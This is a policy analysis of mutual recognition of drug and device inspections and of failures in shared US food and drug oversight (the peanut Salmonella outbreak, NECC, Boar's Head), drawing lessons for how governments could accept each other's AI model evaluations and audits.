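The US and the EU first agreed to rely on each other's drug inspections in 1998, but they never fully carried out the agreement. *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) contains its replacement. A European authority has to be "capable" in the FDA's judgment, and the FDA has to be "equivalent" in the EU's. Neither word requires identical procedures, so both tests are closer to "at least equal to" than to "same as".

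The EU had one authority to assess. The FDA had 28 countries' authorities, because EU law sets the requirements but leaves each country some discretion in applying them, as FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) explains. Each authority had to meet seven criteria:

- It has the legal power to inspect against a manufacturing standard.
- It manages conflicts of interest ethically.
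- It can evaluate risks and reduce them.
- It keeps proper oversight of the plants in its territory.
- It has enough resources and uses them.
- Its inspectors have the training to spot practices that could harm patients.
- It can act to protect the public from poor drugs.

EU countries already audited one another's inspectorates, so the FDA began by observing those audits. The auditors used 78 indicators and accompanied inspectors on plant inspections. The audited country then sent the FDA the audit report, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who wrote them, and a list of its plants. The FDA had 70 days to decide after receiving a translation. Its two teams could assess two countries at a time.

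FDA staff began observing the audits in 2014 (Abdoo, 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex to the U.S./EU Mutual Recognition*). The annex's new text set interim deadlines and a final deadline of July 15, 2019. If every country submitted its documents on time and the FDA still missed the final deadline, the arrangement would end. Slovakia was the last country recognized, on July 11, 2019, four days before the deadline (European Medicines Agency, 2026, *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement*). The threat of termination probably helped the FDA finish on time.

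Authorities for animal drugs needed a separate round of assessments, partly because many countries regulate those drugs through a different agency. The FDA recognized the first 16 in May 2023 and finished the rest in May 2026. Even between governments with similar laws and long experience of each other, it took about five years to cover human drugs and another three to go from the first animal drug recognitions to the last.

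### What each side can still refuse

Under the agreement, accepting an inspection means relying on its factual findings, but each side still decides what to do about them. If a European authority issues a statement of non-compliance, the plant's products can't be sold in the EU. The FDA might respond to the same findings with a warning letter, which is only advisory.

A regulator may also reject the findings in specific circumstances, such as when the report contains contradictions or defects are found in drugs already on sale. It must give its reasons and can ask for clarification, which normally includes input from someone on the inspection team. If the problem is with the inspecting authority rather than one report, the regulator can suspend recognition of that authority.

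Either side may inspect a plant itself after notifying the other in writing, and the local authority may join the inspection. Under the text, such inspections should be exceptions. Normally, a side asks the local authority for its report, which the authority must send within 30 days, or for a new inspection, a request it must answer within 15 days. If the authority declines, the side that asked may inspect the plant itself.

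Recognition also requires ongoing oversight. The FDA requires an audit of each European authority every five to six years and may observe the audit. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) reports nine such on-site audits in 2025, and an FDA representative attended every meeting of the group that year.

Accepting another country's inspections requires exchanging full reports, which often contain trade secrets. A 2012 law lets the FDA share certain trade secrets from drug inspections with a foreign government without the owner's consent. The FDA must first certify that the government has the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect them, and then get a written commitment. A Slovak drug inspector can therefore see some trade secrets under an agreement between agencies, but the ordinary state agreement doesn't give an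 American state food inspector access to any.

### How many inspections the agreement has replaced

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the FDA used European inspection reports in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal year 2019, more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. The number fell between 2020 and 2023 because European inspectors were traveling less during the pandemic too. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports 198 for 2024 across all of the FDA's recognition agreements.

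The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 inspections by partner authorities for 2025, while the agency's annual report to Congress counts 393. The report to Congress also covers animal drugs and more kinds of biological product, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until the FDA reconciles the two numbers, neither is good evidence that reliance is rising or falling.

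FDA drug inspections in Germany fell from 69 in 2019, the year the FDA recognized the German authorities, to 20 in 2023, according to GAO figures. That is a drop of 71 percent, compared with 36 percent for FDA drug inspections everywhere. The FDA's reliance on German inspection reports probably accounts for much of the difference, though inspections in one country could have fallen for other reasons.

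Companies have complained that the FDA still inspects them too often. An industry survey of 26 large drug companies, described in *More FDA Inspections again*, found that FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023 and that about three-quarters were of a kind the agreement should cover. But *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data*, from the European drug industry association EFPIA, later reported 25 percent fewer inspections than in 2015–2019 and concluded that "reliance appears to materialise". The foreign inspections that still take place generally last as long and cover as much as before.

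Some of the remaining visits have good explanations. The FDA may want to follow up a confidential tip, or the European report may have covered a different part of the plant. Sunscreen is a drug in the United States and a cosmetic in Europe, so a European drug inspector may have had no reason to look at a sunscreen factory. The FDA can ask for an inspection, but the local authority doesn't always have the staff to do it in time.

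All these numbers measure saved trips. They are decent evidence that recognition saves effort, but they don't show whether drugs became safer or whether European inspectors missed problems the FDA would have caught. There is very little evidence about recognition's effect on safety. A National Academies committee that studied such agreements around the world for the FDA found a surprising lack of data on how well they work, Abdoo reports.

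### The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme

Many of the tools the FDA used to assess European authorities came from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an informal arrangement that describes itself as non-binding. Its 57 member authorities share a guide to good manufacturing practice, train inspectors together and exchange information voluntarily.

Joining PIC/S is hard. Under its *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025), an applicant assesses itself against the same 78 indicators, sends the supporting documents and pays 24,000 Swiss francs. A team from member authorities reviews the file, visits the applicant and watches its staff carry out at least two inspections. The applicant must correct any faults, and every member must agree before it can join. The process should take no more than six years.

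Most applicants need three to five years to join PIC/S, according to ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society. The FDA took nearly six and joined in January 2011, as Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Obtains Sought-After PIC/S Membership* (2011) reported. The scheme then reassesses members periodically by the same procedures, so older members have to meet the same standard as new ones. If two members have assessed an applicant under other programs in the past five years, the committee may save work by relying on their reports and waiving the visit.

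But members do not have to accept each other's results. When the pandemic stopped travel, the FDA looked at reports from other members, but according to RAPS, only its own in-person inspections and reports from European regulators could satisfy its legal duty to inspect. Plants it had checked through other members' reports would still need an FDA visit. The reports also varied in quality. GAO mentions one unnamed foreign regulator that sent a three-page report with too little detail to be useful.

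The scheme could also grow because members don't have to accept each other's inspections. It began in 1970 as a binding treaty among ten European countries, and Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside PIC/S* credits its later expansion to the switch to an informal arrangement. Countries unwilling to promise to accept each other's inspections can still learn to inspect in the same way. Some members go further. The authorities of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK have said they want to rely more on one another's inspections, according to *Broader Acceptance of GMP Inspection Reports from PIC/S Countries*.

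Drug companies would like regulators to accept each other's inspections sooner. IFPMA, the international drug manufacturers' federation, argues in *Advancing GMP inspection reliance from pilots to practice* (2026) that regulators may struggle to use trusted authorities' results without a clear legal basis, but shouldn't wait for perfect laws to start trying. Its members would save money from fewer inspections, but experience during the pandemic supports its point about legal basis.

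### One audit for five device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program uses private auditing organizations instead of government inspectors. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States are its members. They recognize the auditing organizations, and a device maker hires one for a single audit that covers every member country where it sells. The auditor checks the device maker against ISO 13485, the international quality standard for the industry, and against each country's additional requirements. It does a full audit every three years and a smaller one in each year between.

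The regulators assess an auditing organization's offices and watch its auditors at work, both before and after recognizing it. This resembles the FDA's inspector audits, except that five governments share the results.

Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5 by a formula. A fault that affects device quality only indirectly, such as a gap in staff training, starts at 1. One with a direct effect, such as poor design control, starts at 3. The auditor adds a point if an earlier audit found the same fault, another if the company lacks a required written procedure, and another if defective devices left the factory, up to a maximum grade of 5.

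Suppose an auditor finds that an insulin pump maker has again failed to check a design change, and that faulty pumps reached customers. The failure gets a grade of 5, with 3 points for the failure itself, 1 because it is a repeat, and 1 because faulty pumps reached customers. The auditor must report a grade 5 fault to the regulators within five working days. The same deadline applies if it finds more than two grade 4 faults.

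Two auditors who find the same fault should therefore give it nearly the same grade. But the formula doesn't include how dangerous the device is. A first design fault gets a 3 whether it is in a pacemaker or a hospital bed, and regulators have to work out which matters more. A version for AI audits would need a separate estimate of possible harm.

The regulators use the same report in different ways. Canada has required the audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection but still does its own inspections when it suspects a problem. Australia, Brazil and Japan can use it as evidence for their own approvals. The EU is only an observer, though its device auditors may take the reports into account.

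The regulators judged a pilot from 2014 to 2016 a success and then began regular operation. As the Canadian deadline approached, small manufacturers complained that the audits were too long and expensive, and the program cut audit times for some of them. A company that sold only in Canada gained little from an audit designed to satisfy five countries. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's pollution audits before the experiment there. The regulators' observation visits only partly guard against lenient audits. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing these auditors with government inspectors at the same factories.

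### The order of steps

| Step | US–EU drug agreement | PIC/S | Device audit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Comparable laws | Shared manufacturing guide | ISO 13485 plus national requirements |
| Proof of competence | Assessment of each authority | Assessment before joining, then reassessment | Regulators assess and observe private auditors |
| Confidentiality | Written commitments | Separate agreements between members | Auditors' contracts allow sharing with regulators |
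| Reliance | Duty to accept findings, with exceptions | Voluntary | Each regulator decides |
| Own inspection | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All three follow much the same sequence, although PIC/S leaves the later steps to its members. Regulators agree on what an inspector should look for, check that the other side's inspectors can do it, arrange to protect secrets, and only then use their results. They keep the right to do their own inspections, which makes it easier to sign an agreement because a government that turns out to be wrong about its partner can still send its own people.

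### Could a British or American AI test count in Europe?

A foreign evaluation of an AI model can currently count as evidence in the EU, but no agreement obliges the EU to accept it. Under the EU code of practice, a signatory's outside evaluators should have expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. These criteria do not exclude a foreign government's institute.

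Suppose UK AISI tests whether an unreleased model from Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, can help someone make biological weapons. Tamarack could include the British report in its submission to the EU AI Office and argue that it has met the code's requirement for that risk. It could do the same with a report from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, or from a private American evaluator. The AI Office could find the report convincing, ask for more evidence, or use its power to test the model itself.

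Tamarack is in a weaker position than a drug company. A European regulator that rejects an FDA inspection has to explain why to the FDA, but the AI Office doesn't have to explain a rejection to UK AISI, and Tamarack can't be sure in advance that the test will count.

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may be authorized to carry out the formal assessments required for some high-risk AI systems. The duties on the most capable general-purpose models are separate, and no equivalent article covers foreign evaluations of those models. The EU would need a new agreement, and possibly a change in the law, before it could promise to accept such evaluations.

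Before making such a promise, the EU would have to assess the foreign evaluators. The seven drug criteria are a good start, but UK AISI would fail at least two of them. It isn't a regulator, so it has no legal power to demand access to a model or keep a dangerous one off the market. CAISI's access is also voluntary. These weaknesses would disqualify a drug inspectorate, but they matter less for a body that only measures, because the AI Office can do the enforcing. In this respect the institutes are more like the private device auditors than the FDA.

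Developers give UK AISI early access to their models voluntarily, which creates a conflict of interest that drug inspectors don't have. A developer that disliked the institute's last report could stop giving it access, but a drug plant can't shut out the FDA for that reason. EU assessors should ask whether the risk of losing access has ever affected what the institute tested or published.

They would also need to watch a full evaluation, read several past reports alongside the logs, and check the evaluators' qualifications. At the FDA's pace of two assessments every 70 days, the EU could assess the eight non-EU members of the international testing network in 280 days, not counting preparation, which would take much longer. The FDA could build on audits that European countries had already carried out on one another, using a settled list of indicators. AI institutes have run joint tests, but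 they have no program for auditing one another and no common standard for many of the most important evaluations.

### Secret tests and different lists of risks

An assessor has to see the inspectors' work. The FDA could observe an audit of any European authority and read full inspection reports, and it can ask the inspectors what they meant. European officials may not be able to do the same with the classified American cyber tests. If the National Security Agency told the AI Office only that a model had passed, officials there would have less information than the FDA had with its three-page report, and they couldn't tell which attacks the testers had tried or whether they had tried hard.

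Countries might also wonder about the tester's motives. An intelligence agency that finds a powerful new way to break into computers may prefer to keep it secret, and any government may go easy on a company it regards as a national champion. The drug criteria require an authority to manage conflicts of interest, but the questionnaire covers inspectors and companies, and a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to question in this way.

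One partial answer is to have someone both sides trust vouch for the test. France belongs to both the EU and the international testing network. If the US or the UK were willing to give a few French specialists security clearance, those specialists could watch a secret test and tell the AI Office whether it was done competently, without passing on the details. Similarly, under the drug agreement, when the FDA needs to inspect a plant in a European country whose drug authority it hasn't recognized, that country can ask a recognized European authority to do the inspection.

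Even if every test were open, countries that define risk differently could only partly rely on each other's audits. An American cyber report would not cover harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the EU code, just as a European drug inspection doesn't cover sunscreen, which the US regulates as a drug and the EU as a cosmetic. The EU would have to test for manipulation itself or ask the American evaluator to add a test for it.

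Europe could still accept foreign tests one risk at a time. The drug agreement started with most human medicines and added animal drugs later. It still doesn't cover human vaccines. An AI agreement could start with cyberattack tests that don't depend on classified material, where evaluators have the most shared practice. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons could follow if the governments found a way to show each other their methods. As with individual auditors, a substantial change in testing methods should trigger a new assessment.

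### China and other countries outside the network

Most countries, including India, Brazil and China, don't belong to the AI testing network. The drug and device programs give outsiders several ways to take part before anyone has to trust their results. Applicants to PIC/S can attend its training and the open parts of its meetings. The device program's affiliate members may use its audit reports without helping to run the program. An AI network could offer the same options to a country that has no evaluators of its own but wants to know what others have found.

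China is a harder case because it has major AI developers and evaluators of its own. American and European drug regulators have relied mainly on their own inspections there. In January 2024 the FDA counted 487 Chinese plants that made drugs for the American market, and it inspected 90 in fiscal year 2023. It struggles to staff its China office, where seven of the nine investigator positions were vacant in June 2024.

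Recognition is a judgment of a country's inspectors, not its factories, so China's lack of recognition doesn't mean that Chinese plants are bad. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA put 8 percent of its inspections in China in its most serious class, compared with about 22 percent of those in the United States. The FDA chooses which plants to inspect partly by risk, so these figures don't show which country's factories are better, but they are a reason not to judge a product by its government's place in a recognition network.

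Regulators can also share the work of inspecting in a third country. During the pandemic, the FDA began accepting European inspections of plants in places such as India and China. It used about 30 of these inspection reports in fiscal year 2021 but fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were going abroad less. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, case by case.

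Some foreign inspections would be easier with AI than with food or drugs. Chinese developers release many of their models as downloadable weights, so the UK AI Security Institute can test one in London without a visa or anyone's permission, and the EU could use the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But the weights don't show how well the company protects its unreleased models or what it does with them internally. To learn that, inspectors would need access from both the company and the Chinese government.

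Accepting tests by Chinese evaluators is a more distant prospect. China's drug regulator entered the formal application process for PIC/S in 2023, so Chinese officials have been willing to open an inspectorate to foreign assessors. Opening an AI institute with links to national security would be much more sensitive, for China and for other countries. Politics can also stop a technical process, as when PIC/S froze Russia's application in 2022, according to Citeline's *PIC/S Resumes Assessment Of Countries Seeking To Join Inspection Scheme*.

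Chinese and Western evaluators could begin by holding a proficiency test on an open model, using only harmless tasks, and publishing the logs. This would require very little trust, because neither side would have to reveal a secret or accept the other's conclusion.

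## Where cooperative inspection has failed

Since 2008, contaminated peanut butter, steroid injections and liverwurst have killed at least 70 Americans. In each case, a state agency and a federal agency shared responsibility for the plant that made the product.

Cooperative inspection can fail in three ways: the inspector can miss a fault, the agency overseeing the inspector can fail to notice poor work or to act on it, or both can do their jobs adequately but a warning doesn't get from one to the other. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because more training won't help if the inspector had already recorded the fault.

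### What the inspector general found in 2000

The most detailed evidence about the overseer comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Oversight of State Food Firm Inspections* (2000), which came before the FDA's program standards. In the late 1990s states made about 61 percent of the food plant inspections in the FDA's national database, some under contract and some under unpaid partnership agreements. The inspector general found that the states differed in five ways:

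- How they classified results. From 1996 through 1998, more than half of the states never put a contract inspection in the most serious class, while two states put almost a quarter of theirs there.
- What they could enforce. Of 36 states that answered a survey, eight couldn't revoke a food company's license, 13 couldn't see all of its records, and two couldn't embargo food immediately.
- What their laws required. Five of 37 states said their laws weren't equivalent to the federal food statute, and another four hadn't adopted equivalent manufacturing rules.
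- Whom they hired and how they trained them. Most states required a college degree with science courses, but some accepted a high school diploma. Training ranged from under five days a year to over 15.
- How long they spent. The average contract inspection took 2.8 hours in one state and 9.5 in another.

Some of these differences may be harmless. A state that inspects mostly warehouses should find fewer serious violations than one that inspects canneries. The FDA couldn't tell which differences were harmless, because it had no system for ranking plants by risk and was checking fewer inspectors each year. It carried out 253 inspector audits in 1993 and 104 in 1998, when it did none in 21 of the 38 states with contracts. Those 21 states carried out more than half of the contract inspections.

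The audits that did take place were often weak. Usually, an FDA employee visited the plant up to 30 days after the state inspector and compared findings. By then the plant might have changed, and the auditor learned little about how the inspector had worked. FDA staff chose the plants largely by location and by the auditor's schedule. Their reviews of state inspection reports were little better. Of the 17 district offices that oversaw contracts, 14 had no formal criteria for judging the reports, and a reviewer in one office skimmed every tenth report.

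Partnership inspections got even less scrutiny. Under a pilot that began in 1994, Oklahoma inspected every food plant in the state and the FDA inspected none. Oklahoma sent a spreadsheet of results every quarter, but it included no information about the quality of the inspections.

Lack of money explains part of this, since the law at the time set no minimum number of food inspections. But the FDA also depended on the states too much to be strict with them. Officials on both sides saw partnership inspections as a favor to the FDA. The agency couldn't afford to do the inspections itself, so it had little reason to end a bad agreement. It also needed the states' legal powers, because it couldn't revoke a license or embargo food on the spot. Several officials told the inspector general that this made it harder for the FDA to criticize state inspections. A bigger audit budget wouldn't fully solve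 that problem, because an agency that can't replace its inspectors has a reason to avoid looking for faults in their work.

The inspector general didn't assess the state inspections themselves, so the report shows that the FDA didn't know how good they were, not that they were bad.

### The 2011 follow-up

By 2011 the FDA had to audit at least 7 percent of each state's contract inspections. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities in FDA's Oversight of State Food Facility Inspections* found that the FDA had missed this target in 14 of 41 states. That was probably an improvement on 1998, when most contract states had no audits, though the two measures differ.

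The audits also revealed systemic problems in 10 states, but the FDA began corrective action in only four. Failing to act in the other six was worse than missing an audit, because the agency had already paid to find the problems.

FDA officials responsible for 11 states said they would never put a state inspection in the most serious class, whatever the inspector found, even though this went against the agency's own guidance. The database would therefore have recorded even the worst state findings as something milder. Anyone who compared states by their number of serious findings might have concluded that these 11 had the cleanest plants. The states also didn't always tell the FDA whether companies had corrected their violations.

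The FDA agreed fully with four of the five recommendations and partly with the other. Its current rules on failed inspector audits are stricter.

### Peanut Corporation of America

In January 2009, investigators traced a nationwide *Salmonella* outbreak to a peanut plant in Blakely, Georgia. Sundlof (2009), who led the FDA's food center, reported 600 infections in 44 states as of February 9. The outbreak eventually killed nine people.

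The state agriculture department inspected the plant nine times between 2006 and 2008, partly under its FDA contract. Garrison (2009), a senior official there, told Congress that its inspectors had seen no sign of an imminent health hazard. But the company knew that private laboratories had found *Salmonella* in its products 12 times since June 2007, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009), the record of a hearing that February. When the company retested one lot that had failed and got a clean result, its owner wrote to the plant manager, "let's turn them loose then". The head of one of the laboratories told the committee that even 49 clean samples don't cancel one bad one.

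The most important warning, the laboratories' test results, never reached Georgia or the FDA. The laboratories had to report their results only to the company, and no law required anyone to pass them on to the government. Georgia's inspection form had no question about test results, and the FDA's inspectors didn't routinely ask for them.

The inspectors also missed problems they could have seen. A state visit in October 2008 lasted less than two hours and found only minor ones, according to *Officials defend plant inspectors* (2009). Less than three months later, federal inspectors found roaches, mold and a leaking roof. FDA officials told the committee that an ordinary inspection should have caught several of the plant's faults, including a building in poor repair and missing temperature records for the roaster, the machine that kills *Salmonella*.

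Garrison replied that an inspection is a "snapshot in time" and that the company didn't have to show past temperature records. He had a point about the records. A consultant who spotted likely sources of contamination on a walk through the plant already knew about the failed tests, unlike the state's inspectors. But the building was in poor repair in January and probably had been in October.

The FDA's own inspectors had last visited the plant in 2001. In 2008, after Canada rejected a shipment of the company's peanuts that contained metal fragments, the FDA asked Georgia to inspect the plant. Georgia's inspectors found metal scrubbers and a scraper that might explain the fragments, and they also checked general conditions. They didn't test for *Salmonella*, although peanut butter from another company's plant 70 miles away had caused an outbreak the year before. Sundlof admitted that the FDA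 should have told Georgia to sample the plant's surfaces and equipment.

Money may also have mattered. Georgia received $128,000 for its FDA contract, the Gainesville Times reported. Garrison said the contract covered 175 inspections, which works out to about $730 each.

Private auditors did no better. Alonso-Zaldivar (2009) reported in *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* that inspectors hired by the company had missed long-standing sanitary problems. According to Restaurant Business, one firm, AIB, gave the company's Texas plant a certificate for superior quality months before *Salmonella* concerns shut the plant down. Nestlé, a potential customer, sent its own inspectors, who found that the Georgia plant was filthy in 2002 and that the Texas plant had pests in 2006. Nestlé took its business elsewhere, but it had no duty to report the findings to the government.

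Georgia responded with a law on testing. The draft that Garrison gave Congress required food plants to report a contaminated test result by the next business day and keep the records for two years. A rule like that would have covered all 12 failed tests. But Food Safety News' *Georgia Food Processors Get To Dance Around Law* (2012) reported that the state still wasn't getting the improvement its lawmakers wanted at its 740 food plants. The federal Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required most plants to have written safety plans and let the FDA order recalls, both of which the agency had asked for after the outbreak. These powers are useful, but inspectors have to visit a plant to read its records, and the FDA has often missed its inspection deadlines.

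### New England Compounding Center

Compounding means preparing a drug for a particular patient, such as a liquid version for a child who can't swallow pills. State pharmacy boards have traditionally overseen compounding pharmacies, while the FDA oversees drug manufacturers. The New England Compounding Center (NECC) held a Massachusetts pharmacy license but made drugs on a manufacturer's scale.

In the summer and fall of 2012, the New England Compounding Center shipped more than 17,000 vials of an injectable steroid from three contaminated lots, according to Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Health Subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2013). Patients developed fungal meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (April 2013) reported 53 deaths. Almost 700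 other people fell ill.

The FDA had known about the company for a decade. It first inspected NECC in 2002 and sent a warning letter in 2006 for mass-producing copies of manufactured drugs, Pharmaceutical Processing World reported. From 2007 to 2012 it kept receiving complaints, including some from state pharmacy regulators. A House committee report quoted by American Medical News (2013) said the FDA had considered inspections and enforcement during those years, but "they were repeatedly delayed and ultimately canceled". It also said the FDA hadn't routinely alerted Massachusetts to safety problems at NECC and its sister company. Massachusetts, which could take away NECC's license, may therefore not have received the warnings that other states sent to the FDA.

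After the outbreak, the regulators disagreed about who should have stopped the company. House Republicans said the FDA should have closed it. The FDA said the law left its authority over compounding pharmacies unclear and that courts had disagreed about it. The Republican majority's staff wrote the committee report and had a political reason to blame an agency under a Democratic president, but the committee also released internal FDA documents that showed the complaints.

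The FDA needed no power over pharmacies to keep Massachusetts informed, so its legal doubts, though real, don't explain why it failed to do so. Massachusetts could also act quickly once it chose to. According to a House Energy and Commerce Committee (2012) memo, the state health department asked two companies to stop operating because they had the same owners as NECC.

In 2013 Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act, which created a category called "outsourcing facilities" for companies that compound drugs in bulk. The FDA inspects these facilities, and the states remain mainly responsible for ordinary compounding pharmacies. The law makes it clearer who is responsible for a company that registers. But registration is voluntary, so the law does less about a company that behaves like a manufacturer while calling itself a pharmacy, as NECC did. Five years later, the U.S. House of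 Representatives (2018) was still holding hearings on how the law was working.

### Boar's Head

Inspectors at the Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, recorded the plant's faults, which the peanut inspectors had failed to do. In 2024, liverwurst from the plant infected 61 people in 19 states with *Listeria*, and ten of them died. State employees inspected the plant for the USDA under the 1962 program, with federal training and procedures.

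The Week (2024) reported that inspectors had flagged problems on 57 days in about a year, including mold, insects, dripping ceilings and puddles of blood. *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) describes similar records going back to at least 2019. A food law expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that standing water and dripping pipes are breeding grounds for *Listeria*.

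FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) explains part of what went wrong. The plant had to restore sanitary conditions each time inspectors recorded a violation, but a plant can do that without fixing the underlying cause, for example by mopping up puddles without repairing a leaking roof. FSIS concluded that inspectors need better training and tools to recognize when repeated violations point to a systemic problem.

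FSIS seems to share the blame with the people in the plant. State inspectors entered their findings in FSIS's own database, so the agency could have spotted the pattern without hearing from anyone in Virginia. FSIS was also reviewing its own conduct. The USDA's inspector general opened a separate inquiry in October 2024 (Henderson, 2024, *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*). The administration then removed the inspector general, and Food Safety News questioned what would happen to the inquiry (*With the OIG ousted, what happens to investigation of FSIS’s handling*). The office doesn't appear to have published any findings.

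FSIS tested the plant's finished products every month, its highest testing frequency for any plant, but never identified the problem. In July 2024, during the outbreak, investigators took 81 samples in the plant. Only one tested positive, and it came from a pallet jack that workers moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. State laboratories in Maryland and New York found the outbreak strain in the liverwurst itself.

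FSIS now has inspectors check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for *Listeria* risks such as leaks and condensation. Its new agreements with the states set out who supervises state inspectors and how they must be trained. When the company announced that it would reopen the Jarratt plant, the USDA said federal rather than state staff would inspect it, according to *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials* (Henderson, 2025). The plant reopened in February 2026.

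From January 2027, inspectors will also take four surface swabs whenever they collect a product sample, according to Beach (2026), in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*. A rough calculation suggests this could help a lot. If every sample at Jarratt had a 1 in 81 chance of testing positive, 12 monthly product samples would have found *Listeria* about 14 percent of the time:

1 − (80/81)¹² ≈ 0.14

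Adding four swabs each month would bring the total to 60 samples a year and raise the chance of detection to about 53 percent. One positive sample is a very weak basis for that estimate, and FSIS hasn't published the results of its pilot. Even with the added swabs, the plant would have had nearly an even chance of going undetected all year, so the agency still needs to act on what inspectors see.

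It is too early to say whether the changes have worked, and the public still doesn't know whether anyone will face charges. In *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands*, Marler (2026), a food safety lawyer and strong critic of the company, describes receiving 78 pages of records that didn't answer his question.

### Federal inspectors have failed too

State officials can fairly reply that federal inspectors miss things too. Fortune (2025) reported green mold, "unidentified slime" and other violations at three more Boar's Head plants. Federal employees inspected two of them, in Arkansas and Indiana, because those states have no agreement like Virginia's. The FDA itself inspected NECC, issued a warning and left it open. It also went more than seven years without visiting the peanut plant in Blakely.

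In 2000, the states' association, AFDO, similarly questioned whether every FDA district office was able to judge state inspections. The inspector general agreed that expertise varied and found that training hours for FDA staff had fallen 41 percent between 1992 and 1998. FSIS has acknowledged that its funding for state meat inspection had not increased since fiscal year 2020, which left the states to pay the extra cost.

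This is a good argument against just replacing state inspectors with federal ones. At Jarratt, for example, the state inspectors whom the change replaces had already recorded the violations. The change may still help, because an inspector and a supervisor in the same agency have less reason not to talk to each other. But none of these investigations compared how often state and federal inspectors miss the same faults, so they can't show which inspectors are better.

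### When the developer pays the auditor

The peanut company chose and paid its private auditors, as AI developers will under the Illinois act. Nestlé's inspectors, who worked for a buyer, rejected plants that those auditors passed. The comparison is imperfect because the visits were years apart, but it is consistent with the results of the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Illinois avoids one mistake made in the peanut case, because its access rules could let an auditor see failed tests. The peanut company's customers also hired auditors, but didn't require the company to show the auditors its laboratory results.

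A developer could still change testers or repeat tests until it got a good result. The head of one of the laboratories the peanut company used believed it had dropped her firm because she found *Salmonella* too often. Suppose an outside test has a 60 percent chance of detecting that a model from Tamarack, the invented developer, can help with a biological weapon. If Tamarack commissions one test, it has a 40 percent chance of a clean result. If it commissions up to three independent tests and reports only a clean one, its chance rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. The annual auditor could uncover this by asking for every test the company commissioned, but might not ask if it checks only the tests promised in the company's framework.

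California might also hesitate to punish a bad auditor, much as the FDA hesitated to criticize the states. If only five firms can do the work, removing one from the state's registry would leave developers with four, some of which may have conflicts of interest.

### When nobody has to act on the findings

Present AI arrangements differ a good deal in what happens after a bad result:

| Arrangement | Who pays the examiner | What must follow a bad result |
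|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | Developer | Company publishes a summary; attorney general may sue |
| California registered audit | Usually the audited company | Nothing in the registry law |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Usually the developer | Developer must reduce serious risks; AI Office may step in |
| Federal cyber test | Government | No public rule |

The EU has the strongest rule, because the duty to reduce risk doesn't depend on a regulator deciding to act. The Illinois act doesn't appear to set a deadline for correcting a deviation or require the state to check the correction.

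Suppose an auditor finds in 2029 that Tamarack released a model before its managers had reviewed the safety tests. The managers review them late, and the auditor concludes that the company substantially complied. In 2030 Tamarack hires a different auditor, who finds the same thing with another model and reaches the same conclusion. Each report is reasonable on its own, but together they describe a company that reviews its safety tests only after release. No official has to read the reports together, and the company may have redacted the relevant details.

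This is the same problem as at Jarratt, except that warnings accumulate more slowly. The meat inspectors produced dozens of warnings in a year, while an AI auditor produces one report a year. Tamarack could have released a dozen models by the time a pattern appeared in three annual audits.

### When each authority expects the other to act

NECC's regulators at least knew the company and had many complaints about it. With AI, officials could each assume that someone else has run a test when nobody has. Illinois might assume that federal officials have checked whether Tamarack's model can help with biological weapons, even though the federal tests cover only hacking. Federal officials might assume that the EU has checked, but Tamarack may have used one of the code's exceptions to skip the outside evaluation.

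A company can also fall between legal categories, as NECC did between pharmacy and manufacturer. An AI model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for instance, is above the European compute threshold and below the American ones.

The interoperability clauses could also create a gap in oversight. If Tamarack chose to follow a federal rule that Illinois had accepted, state officials would have little reason to check the company, and a short-staffed federal agency might assume the state was still checking. Illinois would keep its power to sue but might never hear of a breach. Massachusetts was in much the same position with NECC, because it had the power to act against the company but many of the complaints were in the FDA's files.

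## Ways to organize AI audits across jurisdictions

Food inspectors in Iowa and Oregon mostly visit different plants. If Oregon hires more inspectors, they can visit bakeries that nobody had time to inspect before, and the federal government mainly needs to know that Oregon's inspectors are as good as Iowa's. AI authorities, by contrast, would all examine the same few companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for national rules, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If eleven authorities already audited all five, a twelfth would mostly repeat their work.

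### How far the food comparison holds

Food inspectors duplicate work too, because about half of the state programs don't accept an FDA visit in place of their own. But a second visit to a cannery wastes little compared with a twelfth audit of the same AI company.

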